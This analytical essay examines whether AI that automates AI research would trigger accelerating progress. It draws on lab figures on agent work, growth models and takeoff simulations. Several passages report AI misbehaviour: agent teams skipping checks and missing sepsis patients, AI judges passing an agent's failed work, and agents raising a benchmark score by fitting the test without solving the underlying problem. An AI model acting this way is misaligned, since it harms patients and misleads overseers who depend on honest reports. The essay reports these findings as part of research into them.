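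In October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover running restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

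As drafted, these rules would do little to stop foreign developers from building on Chinese models whose weights are already public. Stricter licensing of future releases could hinder them more, especially in countries without a leading developer. Lambert expects every wealthy state to want its own AI industry and thinks open models are probably the only way to start one. If China stopped exporting its best weights, countries without a leading developer would have to start with weaker models.

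### Why most barriers delay followers

Training a frontier model is becoming more expensive, while reaching a fixed capability is becoming cheaper. Ben Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and Meta's replica of it imply that the total compute cost fell about threefold a year. At that rate, the cost of matching a given system would fall 27-fold in three years. Over the same period, the cost of a frontier run would grow 14-fold at the rate that Cottier and colleagues found. Training a new leading model would then cost over 370 times as much as matching the old one.

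If costs fall by a factor of d each year, a barrier that multiplies a follower's costs by k delays the follower by log k ÷ log d years. When costs fall threefold a year, a barrier that doubles the follower's costs delays it by about seven and a half months, and one that raises them tenfold delays it by 2.1 years. If costs only halve each year, the tenfold barrier delays it by 3.3 years.

The formula doesn't apply to barriers that money can't overcome. A country that can't buy, rent, smuggle or make suitable chips won't reach human-level AI by waiting for better methods, unless those methods eventually work on the chips it has. The formula also doesn't apply if everyone who knows how to train such models works for the same few companies and refuses to leave.

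Governments are the most obvious followers with enough money. The United States is spending about $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A $6 billion project would take 0.6 percent of that. Many smaller states could afford the same project if they thought their security depended on it. Governments have more trouble hiring, because they pay far less than AI companies. The Soviet bomb shows that a determined state can overcome a shortage of experience, though this may take years.

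Private funding for AI is less dependable than it looks. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) cites a paper by the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh on the four largest spenders and Oracle. Their combined capital spending rose from 38 percent of operating cash flow in 2020 to a forecast 113 percent in 2026, so they have to borrow or raise the difference. If lenders lost confidence, fewer companies could afford to try to reach human-level AI first. The effect on companies trying to catch up is less clear, because they would also find it harder to raise money, but chips that failing companies had already bought would probably become cheaper to rent.

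### Who could follow after one, three and five years

The following estimate combines these points for the hypothetical first system. It rests on seven assumptions:

1. The final training run costs $1 billion at rental prices on the day the first developer shows its system.
2. A follower's total compute bill, including experiments, is four times the cost of its final run. This is the top of the range that Cottier and colleagues use and close to the figure for MiniMax. It comes to $4 billion.
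3. Staff account for a third of the total, which raises the cost to $6 billion.
4. A project takes one year and pays the prices that apply when it starts. To finish in year three, it must start in year two.
5. The cost of matching the system falls threefold a year in the fast case and twofold in the slow case.
6. Followers can rent enough chips and hire enough experienced people, and nobody publishes or steals the weights.
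7. The most that an organisation will put into one project is $10 billion for the largest technology companies, the leading AI developers and the governments of the United States and China, which together number about ten. It is $1 billion for smaller AI companies and other rich states, of which there may be dozens, and $100 million for perhaps hundreds of other large companies, research consortia and smaller states.

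| Finished by | Cost, fast case | Who could pay, fast case | Cost, slow case | Who could pay, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $6 billion | About ten organisations | $6 billion | About ten organisations |
| Year 3 | $670 million | Dozens | $1.5 billion | About ten organisations |
| Year 5 | $74 million | Hundreds | $375 million | Dozens |

Fewer organisations would reach human-level AI than could afford to build it. Some wouldn't try, because renting the first developer's system would be cheaper than building their own. Others would fail for lack of skill, though in the fast case a second attempt two years later would cost a ninth as much.

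The size of the first system matters more than any other assumption. If it needed 10^29 FLOP, as a model with ten times as many active parameters would, every cost in the table would be 100 times higher. A follower would have to pay $600 billion to finish within a year, nearly three times Amazon's capital spending for 2026. Even in the fast case, a project that finished in year five would cost $7.4 billion, which only about ten organisations could pay. The objection is therefore strongest if human-level AI needs far more compute than the hypothetical system.

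Assumption 6 could be wrong in either direction. A chip shortage or an effective export ban would delay some organisations for longer than the table indicates, while published or stolen weights would let others get human-level AI much sooner.

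## How much of the work of building AI is done by AI

Copies and rivals would make human-level AI more common but not better. Improving it depends on premises 4 and 5, that a human-level AI can do most of the work of building AI and that developers will use it for that work.

François Chollet, who created the widely used neural-network library Keras, objected in 2017 that one mind can't do what Good expected of it. His essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* describes the brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary that human intelligence is "largely externalized" in civilisation and that our environment, rather than our brain, is now the bottleneck. AI development fits this description. GPT-4 had hundreds of contributors, who relied on chips, software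 and text that millions of other people had made, so one AI system as able as one of those contributors would amount to one more employee.

That is right about a single system, but the hypothetical developer could run at least thousands of copies, enough to staff a large laboratory. The copies wouldn't have to rediscover what people already know, because they would have learned from human writing in training and could use the same software as people. AI companies already run large numbers of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks step by step with software tools. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The remaining doubt is whether many copies would add up to a working organisation.

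### Whether copies make an organisation

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another.

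The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average cost to $1,445.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than about five for the two weaker models.

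Much of the difference came from checks that no agent was responsible for. The Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it if they did notice. Across the five models, single agents led by 24 points, but this lead shrank to four when Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. Group chats and mutual code review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file.

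These experiments are better evidence of how careful the teams were than of how capable they were. Because the two goals conflicted, a team that missed more patients also spent less money. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview's teams trailed by only three points, and missing checks didn't explain the gaps as clearly. An earlier study by Shen and colleagues, which supplied the data for both tasks, found AI organisations "more effective but less aligned" than individual agents, in the words of its title.

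Copies can therefore form an organisation, but someone has to design it well. In an AI laboratory, the greatest danger would come from errors outside every agent's task, such as a dataset in a format that the training program misreads without reporting an error.

In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that AI systems can improve themselves but expects no intelligence explosion, because "no system exists in isolation" and improving one part turns another into the bottleneck. Running more copies doesn't answer this version of the objection. How strong it is depends on which parts of AI research the systems can do.

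### What AI does in each phase

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into six phases and over 60 tasks. O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American jobs. OpenAI has sorted its agents' work into the same six phases and estimated how often the agents finish a task without help. The table below also draws on TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

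| Phase | What it covers | What agents did at OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, how to divide resources | Very little; planning was a minimal share of their output |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Helped with some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Build | Code and datasets | Finished 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, 29% for training and test environments, 25% for the code that runs finished models |
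| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware, serving customers | Finished 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them |
| Analyse | Results of experiments, behaviour of models | Finished 58% of tasks |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | Finished 69% of tasks |

Agents do worse at building than at communicating, even though they are best known for programming. The code that runs finished models is unusually demanding because it has to work fast and without faults on thousands of chips while customers are using it, whereas a slightly clumsy summary of an experiment is still useful.

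Agents also successfully answered 72 percent of technical questions. OpenAI reported in September that several of its teams saw attendance fall in 2026 at their office hours for colleagues with failing experiments, and that one team stopped holding them. Getting answers from agents saves time for both the experts and the colleagues who would have waited for them.

People still do most of the deciding and designing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of the company's work up to May 2026, reports that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was much worse at choosing goals.

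### Counting code, hours and dollars

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. Before February 2025 Claude's share was in the low single digits. The company's leaders put the figure at 90 percent or more if scripts and experimental code are included. In the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

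Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but no company would have given an engineer that long to make them, so they didn't save four years of work.

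Writing code is only part of building AI, so the share of code that AI writes isn't its share of the whole job. If researchers spent 30 percent of their time writing code and AI took over all of it instantly, they would finish their work at most about 1.4 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.7).

Spending on AI has risen even faster than the amount of code. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The 90th percentile reached $23,000 a day. Part of the rise may come from higher prices rather than heavier use, since GPT-6 Astra, released in September, cost much more per token than GPT-5.6 Sol.

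Measuring agents' working time avoids that problem. By October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). But a night an agent spends on a failed attempt adds as much to this total as a night spent on a successful one. Similarly, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says that an earlier figure, 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

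### Success rates and what can inflate them

Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. In November OpenAI estimated that its agents' unaided success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours had risen from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it had risen from 13 to 35 percent.

The company cautioned that some of the improvement may come from changes in the tasks researchers choose to delegate. Suppose, for example, that agents always finish 70 percent of monitoring tasks and 15 percent of all others. If monitoring grew from 15 to 56 percent of their tasks, their overall success rate would double from 23 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large is unlikely, but a smaller one may have occurred, because agents' output grew notably between January and August in monitoring and technical help, where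 they succeed most often.

The success rate can also fall even as agents improve, because researchers who come to trust their agents may give them harder work.

These rates help to interpret OpenAI's announcement in September that it had achieved an automated "research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Even in October, agents finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of that length.

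AI models do much of the scoring, which is a further source of error. OpenAI's September figures came from an AI classifier and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether Claude had completed a session without needing correction. By that measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A judge built on the same model as the agent may accept the agent's mistakes. For example, if agents succeeded at 40 percent of tasks and the judge passed all of those plus a fifth of the failures, the reported rate would be 52 percent. OpenAI's researchers have found that work that looks finished can need substantial correction, according to TechRadar.

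### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

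The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code used in large training runs, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train its leading models 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more reliable, because both started from the same code.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, finds that most benchmarks of AI research have no human score for comparison, or only a score from people who worked for 8 or 40 hours (METR, 2026). The problems also often don't resemble work at the frontier. METR thinks AI agents may solve textbook problems well without being able to improve algorithms that experts have already optimised heavily.

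In a more ambitious test in April 2026, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, namely whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A method's score is the fraction it closes of the gap between how well the weak supervisor does on its own and how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. If these were 60 and 80 percent, a method that brought the strong model to 70 percent would close half the gap.

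Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, at a compute cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. This partly answers Chollet, because the copies worked as a small research group.

The percentages alone make the comparison look fairer than it was. If the two researchers worked 40-hour weeks, the agents had about ten times as many hours. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always tell whether an attempt had helped. Most importantly, Anthropic found that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A method can do well in a small test by fitting that test's peculiarities. The agents were excellent at raising the score, but it is less clear how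 much progress they made on the safety problem itself.

### Judgement and the source of ideas

Outside such tests, researchers have to decide what to try next without a score to guide them. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models only the work up to each detour and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons and Mythos Preview, a few months later, won 64 percent.

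The human choice had room for improvement in all of these cases, so the result doesn't mean that Claude usually chooses better than a researcher. When Anthropic also tested 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

If researchers took a detour at one decision in ten, combining the two rates gives a rough estimate that Claude would choose better 24 percent of the time (0.1 × 64 + 0.9 × 20). It would choose better more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researchers' decisions were detours. Claude's advice could still be valuable at a lower rate if researchers could recognise when it was better than their own plan.

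OpenAI asked its researchers who had supplied the main ideas behind its two latest leading models. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers in pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data) credited people with every main idea they named, and said models had only helped to implement those ideas.

The answers began to change with GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November. Some pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models, according to Infobae.

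These recollections come from a few people, who may underrate help they received in a long conversation. Ideas can also take months to reach a released model, so the agents available in November may already be contributing more than the history of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests.

How much a lack of good ideas would hold AI back depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at that kind of work. Even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well, each person could direct far more work than before.

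The argument is plausible for small experiments, where a bad choice wastes little, but weaker for deciding whether to commit a billion dollars of computing to one training run. OpenAI's researchers say their agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people need to review closely before scaling it up. Still, one of them had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer.

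### How much faster the research goes

AI developers most want to know how much faster research goes with AI than without it. Asking researchers is the easiest way to find out, but a trial METR ran in early 2025 showed that people can badly misjudge this. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 ÷ 0.80).

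The slowdown result is now out of date, because the trial used models from early 2025 that were far less able to work on their own. The warning about self-reports still applies. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. If they were overestimating by the same factor as METR's developers, the true figure would be about 2.7 times. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same, but Anthropic also expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than four times.

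A gain in personal output doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). AI could still have sped up some tasks by much more. If people did half their work four times as fast and the rest at the old speed, research would go 1.6 times as fast.

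OpenAI's staff indirectly gave an answer in the same range. The company asked what they would give up to keep using leading coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, and output is proportional to headcount, the agents multiply output per person by about 1.7. If output rises only with the square root of headcount, because each extra person adds less, the multiplier falls to 1.3.

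Measuring the models' progress relies less on opinion. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. That is 17 percent faster, a small change next to an eightfold rise in code. Even this difference may not be due to AI, because the two figures come from different versions of the index and developers also had more chips. On the other hand, the work agents did in the autumn of 2026 will mostly affect later models.

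### What it means that Claude leads 26 percent of the work

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works autonomously. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, AI leads, completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

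By August, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude judge assigned the levels of AI contribution. Over 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or higher, but none was at level 5.

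The rise from 1 to 26 percent may exaggerate how sudden the underlying change was. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all past the threshold within months. The estimates could also be wrong because the records may contain little about conversations in which senior staff choose the company's direction.

The ratings are also uncertain. Epoch AI calls its own attempt to apply the scale quite subjective. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Outside evaluators with access to the same records could rate a sample of the tasks, which would show how far the Claude judge can be trusted.

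### How to recognise full automation

AI research would be fully automated if every necessary task were at level 5. AI systems would then identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. An AI could design and build its own successor in this way.

The tasks needed to build AI may change as more of the work is automated. Epoch AI points out that AI researchers might not need to write memos summarising their results if they can share the results in other ways. A task that nobody needs to do any more shouldn't count against full automation.

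The most direct test would be to compare AI systems working alone with a group of people and AI working together. A developer could give each group the same fixed amount of compute and the same time to produce a model, from choosing the research questions to the final training run. If the people made no difference to the quality of the model, research at that scale would be fully automated. The developer could try this with small models first, though success there wouldn't guarantee success with large ones.

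Such a test separates what AI can do from what a company lets it do. A careful company might stay at level 4 because it still requires human approval at every step, long after the approvals have stopped improving the results, while another could reach level 5 through carelessness if it simply stopped checking the AI's work.

Without such a test, the best signs would come from the phases where AI now does the least. Developers could record how often people overrule an agent's choice of experiment, and whether the research goes better when they do. They could also ask OpenAI's question about main ideas again for every new model. Full automation would be close if people rarely overruled the agents, did not improve the research when they did, and credited AI with most of the main ideas.

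Almost full automation of AI research is very different from full automation, because the work left to people limits the overall speed. By Amdahl's law, if people still did 5 percent of the work at their old speed, research could go at most 20 times as fast, even if nothing else, such as a shortage of compute, slowed it down. If people did 1 percent, the limit would be 100 times.

Anthropic has already run into a small version of this problem. When its engineers began merging more code, human review became a bottleneck, as Chollet would have predicted. The company now has Claude check proposed changes as well. In a retrospective test, Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, claude.ai.

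## When AI-driven research would keep accelerating without more inputs

If AI systems did all the research needed to build their successors, research would speed up at once, because a developer could run many more copies of them than it could hire researchers. It is less clear whether research would then keep accelerating with the same chips and no more people. Better systems do more research, but each improvement also uses up one of the easier ideas.

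### Deriving the condition

Economists usually describe this balance with a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI, the model tracks algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a better method lets a developer train an equally good model with half the compute, A has doubled. How fast A rises depends on the amount of research labour, L, and on how high A already is:

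rate of increase of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ only sets the units. The exponent λ measures crowding among researchers, as it did among copies. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6). The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 29 percent. Most technologies behave like this. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep growing at a steady rate.

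Now let AI do the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises, even without more chips or people. If β is larger, growth slows. If they are equal, A keeps doubling at regular intervals.

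A describes the compute needed to train a model, but the number of copies depends on the compute needed to run one. Replacing L with A therefore assumes that the two fall together, which they needn't do.

Many authors combine the exponents into a single number, r, called the returns to research. In the derivation above, r equals λ ÷ β, and progress accelerates if it exceeds 1. But definitions of r vary. Some authors count only savings in compute, others add gains in ability, and others reduce λ because research also needs experiments. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses r for the pace of research before any help from AI. Estimates from different papers are comparable only when written as λ ÷ β, with any adjustments stated.

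### Why meeting the condition need not mean a fast takeoff

Two cases with λ at 0.6 show how much the exponents matter. With β at 0.8, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(0.6−0.8), or 0.87, so growth slows by 13 percent per doubling. With β at 0.5, the multiplier is 2^0.1, or 1.07, so growth speeds up by 7 percent. If the first doubling takes a year in each case, the model gives:

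| | β = 0.8 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (λ ÷ β) | 0.75 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 6th doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| 11th doubling | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 years | 10 years | 7.5 years |

In the accelerating case, each doubling time is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many of them add up to a finite period of 1 ÷ (1 − 2^−0.1), or about 15 years, at which point the model's A is infinite. No real system can become infinitely efficient, so the equation must stop applying before then. But even in this model, which meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration and has no upper limit, A takes seven and a half years to grow a thousandfold.

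The starting speed can matter more than the exponents. If the first doubling took a month instead of a year, every time in the table would be one-twelfth as long. The slowing case would then reach a thousandfold improvement in 20 months, far sooner than the accelerating case would with a first doubling of one year.

Burtsev draws the same distinction with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It compares how much a gain in AI ability raises later research productivity with how much harder that gain makes the next one. Above 1, improvements compound from one generation of systems to the next, and below 1 they die away. More money or chips can speed up research without changing this number, so rapid progress isn't evidence that AI development has crossed the threshold. A developer could also cross it before anyone could distinguish the result from ordinary progress.

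### What past research shows about returns

Nobody has yet observed AI systems doing all the research, but λ ÷ β can be estimated from periods when people did it. If A grows at a steady rate, L^λ must be rising as fast as A^β, because otherwise the growth rate would change. So λ ÷ β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. If efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research labour, λ ÷ β would be 1.4.

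Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected such estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They explain the threshold with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two copies finish them in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows down. Progress therefore accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

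Most of the central estimates for real fields are above 1. The table adds a newer estimate for language models from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*:

| Field | Central estimate of λ ÷ β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Game-playing systems (data needed for training) | 1.6 | – |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
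| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |

These results make self-sustaining acceleration plausible but don't establish it. The vision figure is based on the compute needed for training, but the number of AI systems doing research depends on the compute needed to run them. The estimate also measures research effort by the number of people in the field. If the quality of the average researcher changed, or if the growing supply of chips caused some of the progress, the true returns could be lower or higher. Even for vision, the range includes values below 1.

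Eth and Davidson also point out that progress can be fast even as it slows down. If returns are 0.7 and there is no crowding, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. If the first doubling takes one month, AI software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. They think this may be similar to how much leading systems now improve each year, though those systems also benefit from more and better chips.

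### How fast algorithms improve

All such estimates depend on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that disagree widely:

| What researchers measured | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute for language models to reach a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Training compute for image classifiers to reach a fixed performance | 2.5-fold |
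| Training compute to match GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |
| Compute to run a model with a fixed score on science questions, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold |
| All improvements to language models, lower estimate | 3.5-fold |
| All improvements to language models, higher estimate | 10-fold |
| Improvements to language models that work equally well at any scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold |

The figure of 2.7 comes from 231 language models and covers only pre-training. Developers also improve models through later training, better data and better use of the finished model, so estimates that include these gains should be higher. Whitfill and colleagues estimate the total at 3.5-fold a year, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates it at tenfold. Developers have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024, which makes it hard to tell which estimate is right.

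The estimate for running models matters most for how many AI researchers a fixed number of chips can run. Gundlach and colleagues inferred it from the falling prices of open-weight models, after removing the effect of better hardware. Its 90 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold, partly because the data cover few models over a short period.

The lowest figure in the table raises a more basic problem. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations, then estimated how much compute each innovation would save in a very large training run. Together, the innovations made training 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But changes that save a larger share of compute in larger runs contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest multiplied efficiency by only about 2.6. If future improvements follow the same pattern,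 a developer whose compute had stopped growing would benefit much less from new algorithms than past growth rates suggest.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more compute every year and could test those methods. If its compute were fixed, a developer, or an AI system told to improve itself, would have reason to look for methods that work better at its existing scale. Nobody knows how many of those methods remain to be found.

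### How much progress might fit into a year

Even a reliable value of λ ÷ β would only show whether progress accelerates. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates how much progress would follow. It assumes that a developer replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and that the developer's compute stays fixed.

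This gives the developer 900 times as much research labour, but research speeds up by much less. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, the shortage of compute for experiments halves the effect of labour, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.3. Having 30 times as many researchers then speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8 (30^0.3). Making each researcher 30 times as fast helps more, because faster thinking doesn't cause crowding. It speeds up progress by a further factor of 5.5 (30^0.5), for a total of 15. After comparing this with surveys of AI researchers, Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They assume that software had recently been doubling every three months, so the median implies a first doubling in about 11 days.

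For returns to research, they started from the measured figure for computer vision and adjusted it step by step:

| Adjustment | Running estimate |
|---|---|
| Measured returns in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable systems (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pre-training (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Training runs stop getting larger (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
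| Fewer easy ideas remain by 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The final 1.2 depends as much on the adjustments as on the measurement. The doubling for more capable systems, for example, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Without the doubling, the final figure would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start. Davidson and Houlden account for some of this uncertainty with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a roughly 60 percent chance that progress accelerates at first.

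They also assume that software can improve only so far. They estimate that the first systems able to automate AI research could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching a limit. They reached these figures by comparing AI training with human learning, then guessing how much better than human learning an ideal method could be. They call the result a massive remaining uncertainty. Returns fall steadily as software approaches the limit. If returns start at 1.2, they drop below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, and each doubling after that takes longer than the one before.

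Combining these ranges in a simulation gave the following chances:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT's first model from o3. Fitting that much change into one year would be very disruptive, but much slower than the takeoff within days that Bostrom once considered possible. Davidson and Houlden think a 30-fold speed-up, averaged over a year, would require a fundamentally new approach to AI.

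The main simulation may exaggerate the speed-up because it begins with full automation, by which point less capable systems would already have found many of the easier improvements. A version in which AI gradually takes over research led to the same broad conclusions. The simulation also holds the supply of compute fixed, which biases the result towards a smaller speed-up, since developers would probably keep buying chips.

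### Whether more copies can stand in for better ones

In Jones's model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same reasoning, a developer could make up for any weakness in its AI systems by running more of them.

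An experiment by METR, described by Cunningham and colleagues, gives some support to this objection. METR had AI agents work on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared their cost with that of human contributors. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People cost more, at about $2,500 for each one percent of extra speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. For these agents, at least, doubling the budget produced far less than double the useful research.

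Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research AI systems produce per unit of compute on tasks they can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks they can do. If only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their own tasks ever faster, but people still have to do the rest. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, so each task gets less compute. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, because extra improvement in one can't make up for too little in the other.

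The test for efficiency is still λ ÷ β. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows slightly more than 2.5-fold a year and research staff slightly less than 2.4-fold. The ratio of their growth rates is 1.07, just above the threshold.

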